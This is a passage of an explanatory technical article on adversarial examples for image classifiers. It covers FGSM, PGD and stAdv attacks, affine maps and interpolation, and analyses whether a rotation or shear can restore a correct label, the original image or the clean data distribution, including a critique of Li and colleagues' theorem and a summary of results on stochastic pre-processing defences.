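# Can rotations and other affine transformations restore adversarial images to the clean data distribution?

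## Adversarial images, affine maps and three meanings of "restore"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an altered photograph of a cat looks the same to a person, but an image classifier labels it "dog". *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term, and researchers have proposed defences ever since, some of which transform the image before classifying it. Rotating the altered photograph by a few degrees, or shifting, enlarging or slanting it, may change the classifier's answer, sometimes back to "cat".

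Li, Cao and colleagues (2021) interpreted that effect ambitiously in *Learning Defense Transformers for Counterattacking Adversarial Examples*. They proposed that the right transformation moves an adversarial image back to the distribution of clean data. "Back" could mean several things here, and precise definitions show how they differ.

### Classifiers and perturbations

A digital image is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them (three colour values per pixel), which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. A classifier $h$ turns the list $x$ into one score $z_k(x)$ per class and answers with the class that scores highest:

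$$h(x) = \arg\max_k z_k(x).$$

Take a picture $x$ whose true label is $y$. Under Li and colleagues' definition, $\tilde{x}$ is an adversarial example if

$$h(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad d(x, \tilde{x}) \leq \varepsilon,$$

where $d$ is some measure of distance and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. The difference between the two pictures, pixel by pixel, is the perturbation $\delta = \tilde{x} - x$. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, also require that the classifier got the original right, $h(x) = y$. That extra condition matters for any talk of restoring: if the classifier misread the cat to begin with, there is no correct answer to return to. An attacker who accepts any wrong label runs an untargeted attack, and one who insists on "dog" runs a targeted attack.

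Papers on adversarial images mostly measure the perturbation $\delta$ with two distances. The largest pixel change is $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, and the Euclidean length is $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. *Is PGD-Adversarial Training Necessary?* (2018) gives the usual limits on the largest pixel change as 0.3 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so 8/255 allows a change of eight levels up or down. If all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image change by 8/255, the Euclidean length of the perturbation is about 1.74.

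Both distances compare each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other picture, so they measure similarity poorly when a picture moves. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) point out in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* that shifting a picture by one pixel can produce a large Euclidean distance, even though a person would call the two pictures the same.

### How attackers compute the change

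Most attacks start from the loss $L(x, y)$, the number that training pushes down and that is large when the classifier gives the true class a poor score. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image tells an attacker, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would make the loss grow. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes one step on that information:

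$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x, y)\right).$$

Each pixel value moves up or down by exactly $\varepsilon$, unless its gradient is zero. Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear score $w^\top x$ to explain why such a small change is enough. Adding $\varepsilon \, \text{sign}(w)$ to the image raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute value of the weights. The effect on the score therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$.

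Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single step with many smaller ones. In the version of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ pulls the result back into the allowed region around $x$. (For a limit on the largest pixel change, $\Pi$ just clips each value to within $\varepsilon$ of the original.) The attacker usually begins at a random point inside the region and may restart from several. A number after the name, as in PGD-10, gives the count of steps. PGD has aged well: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

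PGD keeps increasing the loss until its steps run out, even after the label has flipped. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the Carlini–Wagner attack as a search for the smallest perturbation that still succeeds. This tends to leave the image just across the decision boundary, such as the one between "cat" and "dog". The assumption that adversarial images lie near the boundary is therefore safer for Carlini–Wagner than for PGD.

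Other attacks deform the image without adding noise. In stAdv, by Xiao and colleagues, each output pixel has its own small displacement, two numbers that specify where in the original to take its colour from. The attacker minimises the sum of a term that falls as the classifier moves towards the wrong label and a penalty on differences between the displacements of neighbouring pixels, which keeps the deformation smooth. Shifting the whole image sideways has zero penalty because all the displacements are equal. The attack does not limit how much pixel values can change. Li and colleagues call attacks that add something to the image, such as FGSM and PGD, "linear", and attacks that deform it, such as stAdv and the similar ADef, "non-linear".

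### The affine map

An affine map moves pixel coordinates by a fixed rule with six parameters. It sends the point $(u, v)$ to the point $(u', v')$, where

$$u' = a_1 u + a_2 v + a_3, \qquad v' = b_1 u + b_2 v + b_3.$$

The six numbers are usually written as a matrix with two rows and three columns,

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} a_1 & a_2 & a_3 \\ b_1 & b_2 & b_3 \end{bmatrix},$$

which multiplies the column made of $u$, $v$ and 1. Straight lines stay straight and parallel lines stay parallel. The familiar operations are particular choices of the six numbers:

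$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} \cos\alpha & -\sin\alpha & 0 \\ \sin\alpha & \cos\alpha & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{rotation by } \alpha} \quad \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} s_u & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_v & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{scaling}} \quad \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 1 & k & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{shear}} \quad \underbrace{\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_u \\ 0 & 1 & t_v \end{bmatrix}}_{\text{translation}}$$

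Each of these maps leaves the image unchanged when $\alpha = 0$, $s_u = s_v = 1$, $k = 0$ and $t_u = t_v = 0$. Adding a third row 0, 0, 1 makes the matrices square, so they can be multiplied to give any combination of the maps.

An affine map has only six parameters, while an stAdv attacker has two per pixel, or 2,048 for a CIFAR-10 image, so an affine map cannot in general reverse an stAdv distortion. It also has too few parameters to subtract an FGSM perturbation, which has its own sign at each of 3,072 positions. If an affine map recovers the correct label, it will usually have done so without undoing the attack.

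Papers differ in which affine maps they allow, and the set sometimes changes within one paper. Li and colleagues first define the transformation with four numbers (a rotation angle, one scale factor and two shifts), which leaves out shear. The network they train later in the paper outputs the full matrix, which includes shear and unequal scaling.

Sources also differ in two conventions, which makes them harder to compare. The first is the direction of the map. Li and colleagues map positions in the old picture to positions in the new one, while Jaderberg, Simonyan and colleagues (2015), in *Spatial Transformer Networks*, map each new pixel to the place in the old picture where its colour comes from. A scale factor of 2 therefore enlarges the cat for Li and colleagues but shrinks it for Jaderberg and colleagues, and switching conventions also reverses the direction of a rotation. The second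 convention is the position of the origin. Jaderberg and colleagues use coordinates from −1 to 1, so rotations turn about the centre. With the origin in a corner, the same matrix moves part of the picture out of the frame, so Barbany Mayor (2020), in *Affine-Invariant Robust Training*, keeps the central pixel fixed.

### Resampling and empty borders

Pixels sit at whole-number coordinates, and a rotated grid does not line up with them. Software therefore takes each pixel of the new image, finds the matching position in the old one, and computes a value there, a process called resampling. Going from old pixels to new ones instead would leave some new pixels with no value, as *Hierarchical Spatial Transformer Network* (2018) notes. The crudest method of resampling copies the nearest old pixel. The usual method, bilinear interpolation, averages the four surrounding pixels, each with weight $(1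 - |\Delta u|)(1 - |\Delta v|)$, where $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$ are its horizontal and vertical distances from the matching position. If that position is a quarter of a pixel to the right of an old pixel and half a pixel below it, the two left pixels each get a weight of 0.375 and the two right pixels each get 0.125.

Interpolation averages neighbouring pixels, which blurs both the image and the perturbation. Suppose an attacker adds 8/255 to every even column and subtracts 8/255 from every odd one. A sideways shift of exactly half a pixel cancels the whole pattern away from the edges, while a shift of exactly one pixel leaves it at full strength. Real perturbations are less regular, but interpolation weakens them wherever neighbouring values have opposite signs. A small rotation therefore both moves the picture and smooths it slightly, so if the label changes, we can't tell from the label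 alone which effect was responsible.

Rotating, shifting or shrinking an image also leaves parts of the frame empty. Barbany Mayor fills them with zeros, which are black. The fill blends into MNIST's black background, but it leaves black wedges in the corners of a rotated photograph of a cat.

### What a transformation might restore

Call the original cat photograph $x$, the attacked version that reads "dog" $\tilde{x}$, and the attacked version after an affine map $f(\tilde{x})$.

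*Label restoration* means that the classifier now labels the transformed image "cat", so $h(f(\tilde{x})) = y$. An affine map that achieves this is a corrective transformation for that image. Checking this requires the classifier and the true label. *Image recovery* means that $f(\tilde{x})$ is close to $x$, which can only be checked against the original photograph.

*Distribution restoration* means that transformed adversarial images are statistically like clean images of their true classes. The clean distribution is the probability distribution over pairs of images and labels from which Mądry and colleagues, like most of the field, assume the training and test images come. Goodfellow and colleagues link the failures of classifiers to points that do not have high probability under this distribution, and *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) offers a formal argument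 that adversarial examples diverge statistically from clean ones. If they do, there is a statistical difference for a transformation to reverse. Distribution restoration is a property of many images together, so a single image cannot demonstrate it. The definition specifies true classes because a procedure that turned attacked cats into flawless photographs of dogs, and attacked dogs into cats, could match the overall mix of clean images perfectly.

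Any of these can hold without the others. If the classifier labels $\tilde{x}$ "cat" after a 30-degree rotation, the rotation has restored the label. But the rotated picture is far from $x$ pixel by pixel because it is tilted, it still contains the perturbation (slightly blurred), and it has black wedges that the clean photographs lack.

Recovering the image alone is even easier, since the attacked image is already close to the original. If "close" means within 8/255 at every pixel, doing nothing recovers the image, and the classifier still labels it "dog". A stricter standard might require a filter to remove half of the perturbation, but the remaining half may be enough to keep the wrong label and to make such images statistically distinguishable from clean ones. Only exact recovery guarantees all three kinds of restoration. If $f(\tilde{x}) = x$, the correct label returns because the classifier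 labeled $x$ correctly, and doing this for every image restores the clean distribution.

A device that replaced each attacked cat photograph with a randomly drawn clean photograph of another cat would restore the clean distribution exactly without recovering any original image. Such a device is not an affine map, but it shows that restoring the distribution does not guarantee the other two kinds of restoration. The classifier might still mislabel a particular substitute, because it misreads some clean pictures, although its average accuracy over many substitutes would equal its accuracy on clean pictures. Reaching clean accuracy does not imply that the distribution has been restored, because a defence could reach it even if every picture were tilted, with empty wedges at the corners.

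### Attackers who know about the defence

He and colleagues distinguish two kinds of adversary. A static adversary doesn't know about any defence and attacks only the classifier. An adaptive adversary knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence "has been completely specified". With an affine map $f$ in front of the classifier, the static attacker increases the loss $L(\tilde{x}, y)$, while the adaptive attacker increases $L(f(\tilde{x}), y)$. Resampling does not prevent the adaptive attack, because Jaderberg and colleagues derive gradients through bilinear interpolation for both the pixel values and the coordinates.

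A static attacker can still know everything about the classifier. FGSM and PGD use the classifier's gradients, so they are "white-box" attacks on it even when the attacker doesn't know the image will be rotated afterwards. Li and colleagues use "white-box" only for attackers who also know the parameters of the defence, which makes those attacks adaptive. If a corrective transformation works on static attacks, that shows those particular perturbations are fragile, but not whether an attacker could have found one that survives the rotation.

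### The claim

Li and colleagues assume that adversarial examples tend to lie near the classification boundary and may therefore be vulnerable to transformations. They propose defending against these examples "by pulling them back to the original clean distribution", and they say they have verified, in theory and by experiment, that there are affine transformations that can correct them. As support, they offer a theorem about one layer of a classifier, an experiment that tries random transformations, and a network that computes a matrix for each image.

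The existence claim is about labels: for a given $\tilde{x}$, there is some $f$ with $h(f(\tilde{x})) = y$. The right $f$ may differ between images, and knowing that one exists doesn't tell a defender how to pick it, since trying transformations until the label is correct requires knowing the correct label. The claim about the clean distribution is much stronger, and most of the formalism does not address it. Li and colleagues train their network to minimise the classification loss on the transformed images, plus an optional penalty on the network's weights. This objective has no term for distance from the original image or statistical resemblance to clean images, so a tilted picture of a cat with black corners would satisfy it as well as the original photograph, provided it is classified as a cat.

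## What the mathematics allows

Once its six parameters are fixed, an affine map is simple enough that much of what it can do to an adversarial image can be worked out with algebra. The results differ sharply depending on whether the goal is to restore the correct label, recover the original image, or return adversarial images to the clean data distribution.

### The perturbation moves with the picture

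Suppose the software fills any empty part of the frame with zeros. Each pixel value of the new image is then a weighted sum of at most four old ones,

$$(Tx)_i = \sum_j T_{ij}\, x_j,$$

and the weights $T_{ij}$ depend only on the positions of the pixels, never on their colours. They are the same for a photograph of a cat as for static. The map is therefore a matrix $T$ (for CIFAR-10, 3,072 by 3,072 and nearly all zeros), and matrices distribute over sums:

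$$T(x + \delta) = Tx + T\delta.$$

A transformed adversarial image is the transformed clean image plus the transformed perturbation. For example, rotating an adversarial image of a cat by 30 degrees gives the same result as rotating the clean image and the perturbation separately and then adding them. The transformation acts on both in the same way, so if it moves part of the perturbation out of the frame, it also removes the corresponding part of the clean image.

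Filling the borders with grey changes little, because the grey areas are identical in the transformed clean and adversarial images, which still differ by $T\delta$. The weights used to compute each new pixel are non-negative and sum to at most 1, so a perturbation of at most 8/255 at every pixel stays within that limit after the transformation.

The equation holds only for fixed parameters. A network that computes a matrix from each image, like the one that Li and colleagues train, may produce one rotation for $x$ and another for $x + \delta$, in which case the procedure as a whole is not linear. But once $T$ is set for the attacked image, the output is still $Tx + T\delta$.

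### Symmetries of the clean images

A quarter turn of a square image needs no interpolation, since every new pixel falls exactly on an old one. The matrix $T$ only permutes the pixels, so the perturbation's Euclidean length and largest entry don't change. The rotated adversarial image is therefore the same distance from the rotated original as the adversarial image was from the original. Mirroring the image left to right, which is also an affine map, has the same property.

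The distance to one original is less interesting than the distance to clean images in general. Let $C$ be the set of all clean images, and suppose that $T$ preserves distances and maps $C$ onto itself. (For mirroring, this means that the mirror image of a clean photograph is always another clean photograph.) Then

$$\min_{c \in C} \|T\tilde{x} - c\| = \min_{c' \in C} \|T\tilde{x} - Tc'\| = \min_{c' \in C} \|\tilde{x} - c'\|.$$

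The first step holds because every clean image $c$ is $Tc'$ for some clean image $c'$, and the second because $T$ preserves distances. So the transformed adversarial image is as far from the nearest clean image as the original was. This is true of every such $T$, so choosing a different one for each image doesn't help.

Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of images. Applying an invertible map $T$ to both distributions doesn't change this distance, because each set of images has the same probabilities before the map as its transformed counterpart has after it. If $T$ also leaves the clean distribution unchanged, the transformed adversarial images are as far from that distribution as the original adversarial images were. Distribution restoration concerns each class separately, and the argument applies to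 every class whose clean distribution $T$ leaves unchanged.

Few affine maps are exact symmetries of real photographs. Mirroring is nearly a symmetry for photographs of cats and dogs, but not for pictures with writing in them. A quarter turn is not a symmetry, because photographs of sideways cats are rare. The proof does not apply to maps that are not exact symmetries, and these can move an image closer to the clean set or farther from it. A quarter turn would move an attacked picture closer if it was already sideways. It would probably move an upright cat farther away, because the image would then be both rotated and perturbed.

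### Why the label can come back anyway

The classifier's answer depends on how the perturbation lines up with the classifier's weights, and the length of the perturbation doesn't capture that. Take a linear classifier that answers "cat" when the score $w^\top x$ is positive and "dog" when it is negative. Give it 3,072 weights, each of size 0.01 and random sign. The attacker wants "dog" and may change each pixel value by 8/255, so the best choice is $\delta = -\frac{8}{255}\,\text{sign}(w)$. By the formula of Goodfellow and colleagues, the score falls by

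$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3072 \approx 0.96.$$

Now rotate the picture by a quarter turn. Each entry of the perturbation is still 8/255 up or down, but it now sits over a weight that has nothing to do with its sign. The effect on the score is a sum of 3,072 terms of size 0.00031, about half of them positive and half negative. Such sums typically grow with the square root of the number of terms:

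$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017.$$

Rotation leaves the perturbation's length unchanged but removes about 98% of its effect on the score. If the clean image scored 0.5, the attack lowered the score to −0.46 and changed the label from "cat" to "dog". If the clean image still scores 0.5 when rotated, the rotated adversarial image scores about 0.48 or 0.52, and the label is "cat" again.

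The attacker's pattern needs much smaller pixel changes than a pattern with unrelated signs. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the perturbation that exactly reverses a linear score. It changes every pixel by $2|w^\top x| / \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights, here 30.72. Half of that change brings the score to zero. For a score of 0.5, this is about 4 brightness levels out of 255. A pattern with unrelated signs would typically need about 230 levels to do the same, nearly the whole range from black to white.

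The condition "if the cat itself still scores 0.5" is crucial, because with truly random weights, a rotation scrambles the cat's score as thoroughly as the attack's. To restore the label, a transformation must disrupt the perturbation's score more than the object's. *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) makes this asymmetry explicit by splitting the score after a transformation into $w^\top Tx$, from the object, and $w^\top T\delta$, from the perturbation. Networks train on objects at many positions and scales, so the first term should change little when the object moves. The hypothesis is that this robustness doesn't extend to perturbations, which look nothing like objects.

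For a linear classifier, applying $T$ to an image changes its score by $(T^\top w - w)^\top x$. The correction works only if the vector $T^\top w - w$ is nearly perpendicular to clean images but not to the perturbation. This is possible because clean images are structured (neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, for example), while an attacker can use any direction in pixel space. Whether this condition holds depends on the classifier as much as on the map. The correction also assumes a static attack, since an attacker who expected this quarter turn would align the perturbation with $T^\top w$ and get the full 0.96 back.

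### What real networks change

The example assumes that each weight's sign is independent of its neighbours' signs, so a shift of one pixel removes as much of the perturbation's effect as a quarter turn. This is unrealistic for a network whose sensitivity is similar over patches of several pixels. Suppose instead that the weights share a sign within blocks of 4 by 4 pixels, separately for each colour. There are then 192 independent blocks, and the typical effect after a quarter turn is 0.07, four times as large as before. A small movement removes much less of the effect. After a sideways shift of one pixel, three of the four columns in each block still lie over weights of the right sign, so the effect falls only from 0.96 to about 0.72.

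Convolution matters even more, because a convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position, so a pattern that activates a filter in one place will activate it in another. Sundaramoorthi and Wang (2019), in *Translation Insensitive CNNs*, prove that if such a network never discards positions between layers and averages over all positions at the end, its output is exactly the same for an image and a shifted copy (ignoring the borders). The network would then still classify the attacked cat as a "dog" after any whole-pixel shift, because the same filters would respond to the perturbation at its new position. Networks in common use do discard positions, typically keeping every second one to save memory, and this breaks the guarantee. Sundaramoorthi and Wang cite earlier work showing that a one-pixel shift can change the answer with a probability of 30%. An ordinary convolutional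 network has no such guarantee for rotations, even if it keeps every position.

The assumption of linearity also fails. Networks with ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, are linear only within small regions of pixel space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that an image and its FGSM version lie in different regions, and that the network is less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. It concludes that this falsifies the basic assumption behind Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. An analysis of affine corrections therefore cannot use a single $w$, because the effective weights differ at the clean image, the attacked image and the rotated attacked image. The fall from 0.96 to 0.017 illustrates how misalignment works, but there is no reason to expect the same ratio in a real network.

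### How much the blur removes

Except for whole-pixel shifts, quarter turns and mirroring, affine maps also interpolate, and this does shrink the perturbation. Suppose a new pixel's matching position lies a fraction $a$ of a pixel to the right of an old pixel and a fraction $b$ below it. For a perturbation whose values are independent from pixel to pixel with mean zero, the expected energy (the squared length) is multiplied by the sum of the four squared bilinear weights:

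$$\left[(1-a)^2 + a^2\right]\left[(1-b)^2 + b^2\right].$$

A half-pixel shift on both axes has $a = b = \frac{1}{2}$. Each bracket is then $\frac{1}{2}$, so a quarter of the energy survives and the length halves. An FGSM perturbation that changes every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 would go from 1.74 to 0.87 if its signs were independent. For a random sub-pixel shift, each bracket averages

$$\int_0^1 \left[(1-a)^2 + a^2\right] da = \frac{2}{3},$$

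which leaves on average $\frac{4}{9}$ of the energy, or about two thirds of the length. A rotation through an ordinary angle gives a similar result away from the borders, because the fractions $a$ and $b$ vary across the picture and cover the range from 0 to 1 fairly evenly.

In the linear example, the half-pixel shift reduces the attack's effect on the score from 0.96 to about 0.24, because each perturbation value keeps only a quarter of its weight at its old position. Blur alone can therefore account for a large loss of effect when the movement is small.

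Interpolation weakens smooth perturbations much less than fine ones. Bilinear interpolation at a half-pixel shift multiplies the amplitude of a wave with a period of $p$ pixels by $\cos(\pi/p)$. Alternating columns have a period of 2 and vanish, while a wave keeps 71% of its amplitude at a period of 4, 92% at 8 and 98% at 16. The cat remains recognisable after interpolation because most of what makes it recognisable varies over many pixels. Interpolation preserves an attack that varies over many pixels just as well.

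Attacks may produce smooth perturbations even when the attacker doesn't aim for them. The appendix to a study of randomised defences by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues shows PGD perturbations for classifiers trained on images with different amounts of added noise. The perturbations were visibly smoother for classifiers trained on noisier images, though the comparison uses a single ImageNet picture. If this holds more widely, training a classifier to cope with noise would also make interpolation less effective against attacks on it.

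### Six parameters against thousands of pixels

Six parameters are too few to recover the image exactly unless the attack has some special form, and they allow little approximate recovery either. Ignoring the blur, small changes to the six parameters move the image along six directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A perturbation in a random direction has on average 6/3,072 of its energy, about 0.2%, in any six directions chosen independently of it. The best small movement would cancel no more than that share of the energy, shortening the perturbation by about 0.1%.

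The same count does not rule out restoring the label. In a ten-class problem, a classifier labels an image "cat" when the cat score exceeds the nine other scores. Six parameters can easily satisfy these nine inequalities, which usually hold over a range of values. Images labelled "cat" fill whole regions of pixel space, so a transformed image can regain the label without matching the original photograph, which is a single point.

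The set of clean images lies somewhere in between, and nobody knows its exact shape. If its dimension is more than six below that of pixel space, a six-parameter family of transformed images will generally miss it. Reaching the set is harder than this count suggests, because a slightly shifted clean photograph is still more or less clean. The set therefore extends in some of the directions an affine map can move an image, and moving in those directions doesn't bring the image closer to it.

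An affine map can undo an attack that was itself affine. If the attacker fooled the classifier only by rotating a cat photograph 30 degrees, rotating it back restores the correct label, the image and its place among upright photographs, except for losses from resampling and cropping. Interpolation blurs the picture during each rotation, and a 30-degree rotation about the centre pushes roughly 15% of a square picture out of the frame, which no later map can retrieve. Only quarter turns, mirroring and combinations of the two reverse perfectly.

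An affine transformation can generally undo only part of a smooth deformation such as stAdv's. Any displacement field is the sum of its best affine fit, which has six parameters, and a remainder that stays in place when the affine part is reversed. If the displacements were random, the affine part would hold about 0.3% of their energy (six out of 2,048 dimensions). The share could be much higher for stAdv, which favours similar displacements at neighbouring pixels, but nothing in the attack requires the harmful part of the deformation to be affine.

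### The theorem of Li and colleagues

The theorem that Li and colleagues offer in support of their existence claim concerns a layer of the form

$$h_l(\tilde{x}) = \mathcal{P}(\sigma(\kappa * \tilde{x})),$$

which convolves the image with a filter $\kappa$, applies the ReLU function $\sigma$, and then pools the results with $\mathcal{P}$, which summarises groups of values, for instance by averaging them. Theorem 1 is that a corrective affine map $f$ exists if the layer's output for $f(\tilde{x})$ can be close to its output for the clean image $x$, with the bound

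$$\|h_l(f(\tilde{x})) - h_l(x)\|_1 \leq L S \|x\|_\infty + \|z\|_\infty.$$

Here $L$ is a constant that depends on the filter, $S$ is the size of the image and $z$ is the difference between the clean and adversarial images. Li and colleagues infer that a corrective transformation exists when the right-hand side is small enough.

The right-hand side of the bound contains no parameter of $f$, so its value is the same for a five-degree rotation, for no transformation at all, and for a shift that pushes the entire cat out of the frame. The bound therefore cannot distinguish a map that corrects the label from one that destroys the picture.

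The bound also does not shrink with the attack. When $z = 0$, the adversarial image is the clean image, and leaving it untransformed gives a difference of zero, but the bound is still $LS\|x\|_\infty$. If $S$ counts pixels and the image contains at least one value of 1, this term is $1{,}024\,L$ for a CIFAR-10 image, attacked or not. The term is small only if the image is nearly black or $L$ is very small, and neither depends on the choice of transformation.

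Similar outputs in an early layer also do not guarantee the same label, because later layers can amplify the difference between two images. This happens with adversarial examples. An attacked image of a cat is close to the clean image at the input, and therefore fairly close after one convolution. If that closeness guaranteed the right label, the network would classify the attacked image correctly without any transformation.

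The bound probably has its roots in a result about something else. Li and colleagues cite Sundaramoorthi and Wang for the Gaussian filter they use, and Sundaramoorthi and Wang prove a bound of similar form for an image $I$ and its copy shifted by $s$ pixels, $T_sI$. With average pooling, the layer's output changes by at most

$$C_G N \|I\|_\infty \|W\|_\infty |s|,$$

where $C_G$ measures how steeply the Gaussian and its derivatives change, $N$ is the number of pixels and $W$ holds the filter's learned coefficients. The factor $|s|$ is crucial, since it makes the bound vanish when the shift does. The result establishes that small shifts hardly affect the layer. It is not about repairing anything.

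An analogous bound for attacked images can be derived in two steps. By linearity, $T_s\tilde{x}$ is the shifted clean image plus the shifted perturbation. The perturbation changes the layer's averaged output by at most a constant times $\|z\|_\infty$, and the shift changes it by at most a constant times $|s|\,\|x\|_\infty$. Adding the two gives a bound like that of Li and colleagues, but with the size of the shift restored. This bound is smallest at $s = 0$, so choosing a transformation to minimize it would mean leaving the image unchanged.

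Li and colleagues place the proof in their supplementary material. A proof could add conditions that the printed statement lacks, such as a limit on the size of the map, but it could not make this inequality evidence that a particular transformation corrects a label. In their 2021 abstract, they write that they verify the existence of corrective transformations "theoretically and empirically". In the abstract of the journal version, *Learning defense transformations for counterattacking adversarial examples*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) claim only empirical verification. They don't explain the change there, and the change alone isn't a retraction of the theorem. But the existence claim rests on the experiments, which have to be judged on their own merits.

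### Classifiers that ignore the transformation

A more general limit comes from the classifier. Suppose its answer never changes under any map in some family, so that $h(f(x)) = h(x)$ for every image $x$ and every $f$ in the family. This includes attacked images, and therefore

$$h(f(\tilde{x})) = h(\tilde{x}) \neq y.$$

If a family of transformations, such as rotations, never changes a classifier's prediction, no transformation in that family can correct a misclassified image. The more invariant a classifier is to rotation, the less rotating an image can help.

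The argument requires the classifier to be invariant on attacked images as well as clean ones, so a defender hopes that it is invariant only on the clean ones. *Enhancing Transformation-based Defenses using a Distribution Classifier* (2019) states that a transformation $T$ must leave the classifier giving the true label for both the transformed adversarial image and the transformed clean image. In practice, according to the paper, transformations improve accuracy on adversarial images but reduce it on clean ones. Invariance could plausibly fail on attacked images, because Sundaramoorthi and Wang cite a finding that training on shifted copies produces invariance only for images statistically very similar to the training set, and attacked images may not be similar enough.

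*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest treatment of this tension. It covers defences that apply a randomly drawn transformation to each input. These transformations lower a classifier's accuracy on clean images, so defenders usually train the classifier further on transformed images to recover the accuracy. Gao and colleagues describe this training as "teaching the model to ignore pre-processing altogether" in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* (2022), a summary for a wider audience.

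They make the point exact with a one-dimensional problem. The label $y$ is −1 or +1 with equal probability, the input $x$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance 1, and the attacker may move $x$ by up to $\varepsilon$. The undefended classifier outputs the sign of $x$. The defence adds to $x$ a random number $\theta$ with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$, which shifts the inputs and scatters them. Retraining moves the classifier's threshold from 0 to 1 to match the shift. A majority vote over many draws of $\theta$ then averages out the scatter, so the defended classifier outputs the sign of $x$, just as the undefended one did.

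The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* gives the results for $\varepsilon = \sigma = 1$. Its "robust accuracy" is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. The last column below is the product of the other two, which is the share of all inputs that are correct under attack.

| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
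|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |
| Random shift added | 71.1% | 70.4% | 50% |
| Threshold retrained | 76.0% | 65.8% | 50% |
| Retrained, with majority vote | 84.1% | 59.4% | 50% |

(The appendix in one place prints 67.7% for the robust accuracy in the second row, but its own formula gives 70.4%.) The defence appears to raise robustness by 11 points, but the gain disappears after retraining and voting. The last column shows that, at these settings, the defence never increased the average number of safe inputs. It made the classifier wrong about more inputs before the attack, and robust accuracy excludes those inputs. Gao and colleagues conclude more generally that the observed robustness results from the errors that the defence introduces.

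The theorem extends the example to every threshold between the original and the retrained one. As the threshold moves towards its retrained position, the defended classifier agrees with the undefended one more often and its robust accuracy strictly falls. The proof covers only this one-dimensional problem, so the case for real networks depends on experiments.

The experiments used ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a network with 96.9% accuracy. They applied up to six transformations from BaRT, a defence that chains random image operations, and ran PGD attacks at 8/255 through the defence. After further training on transformed images, accuracy on clean images rose above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose close to 100%. None of the six operations, which included noise, two kinds of blur and a swirl, was an affine map.

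Gao and colleagues found the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with added Gaussian noise. At a standard deviation of 0.25, further training raised accuracy without an attack from 14.7% to 77.9%, and the success rate of a targeted attack from 1.1% to 29.5%. The low starting rate is poor evidence of protection, because a classifier with 14.7% accuracy on ten classes is barely better than guessing. Trained classifiers can still resist the attack. At a standard deviation of 1.0, it succeeded on only 12.3% of images after training, though accuracy was also lower, at 56.7%. Gao and colleagues exempt randomised smoothing from their criticism, which uses Gaussian noise and can certify that a given answer is stable.

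The experiment closest to affine correction is a case study of random rotation. Gao and colleagues rotated each of 1,000 ImageNet images by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees before classifying it with an ordinary pre-trained network. PGD with gradients computed through the rotation, using 50 gradient computations per image and a perturbation limit of 8/255, caused an error on 100% of the images and produced the attacker's chosen label on 99.0%. Averaging the gradient over five rotations at each step gave the same rates with the same total number of gradient computations. They also reran attacks on two published defences that use affine operations, again without averaging over random draws, and succeeded on 99.0% of images with random cropping and 100% with random rescaling and padding. The network in the rotation study had no extra training on rotated images, so invariance doesn't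 fully explain the result. The rotations weren't random enough to stop PGD from finding perturbations that work at most angles.

The trade-off applies to transformations drawn without regard to the image. The theorem therefore does not cover a network that picks a separate matrix for each image, although that network would also fail against a completely invariant classifier. Gao and colleagues allow for a defence that depends on the image when they suggest that future work might confine the variation to adversarial inputs. Earlier, *Stochastic Security* (2020) observed that many successful transformation defences had retrained the classifier on transformed images, and that a transformation which removes the attack while an ordinary classifier stays accurate had "universally proven elusive". The paper presents its own method as the first exception. That method changes pixel values through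 a long random process guided by a model of natural images, and uses no affine map.

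## What a single rotation or shear does to adversarial images

Algebra can show how a rotation might restore the correct label, but measuring how often it does so requires experiments. A good experiment would apply one transformation, chosen in advance, to many attacked images and their originals. It would count how many of the attacked images then get the true label, keep the attacker's label, or get a different wrong label. The originals are needed because a transformation that confuses the classifier on every image will also change many attacked labels. Few published experiments do all of this.

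### Angles picked for each image

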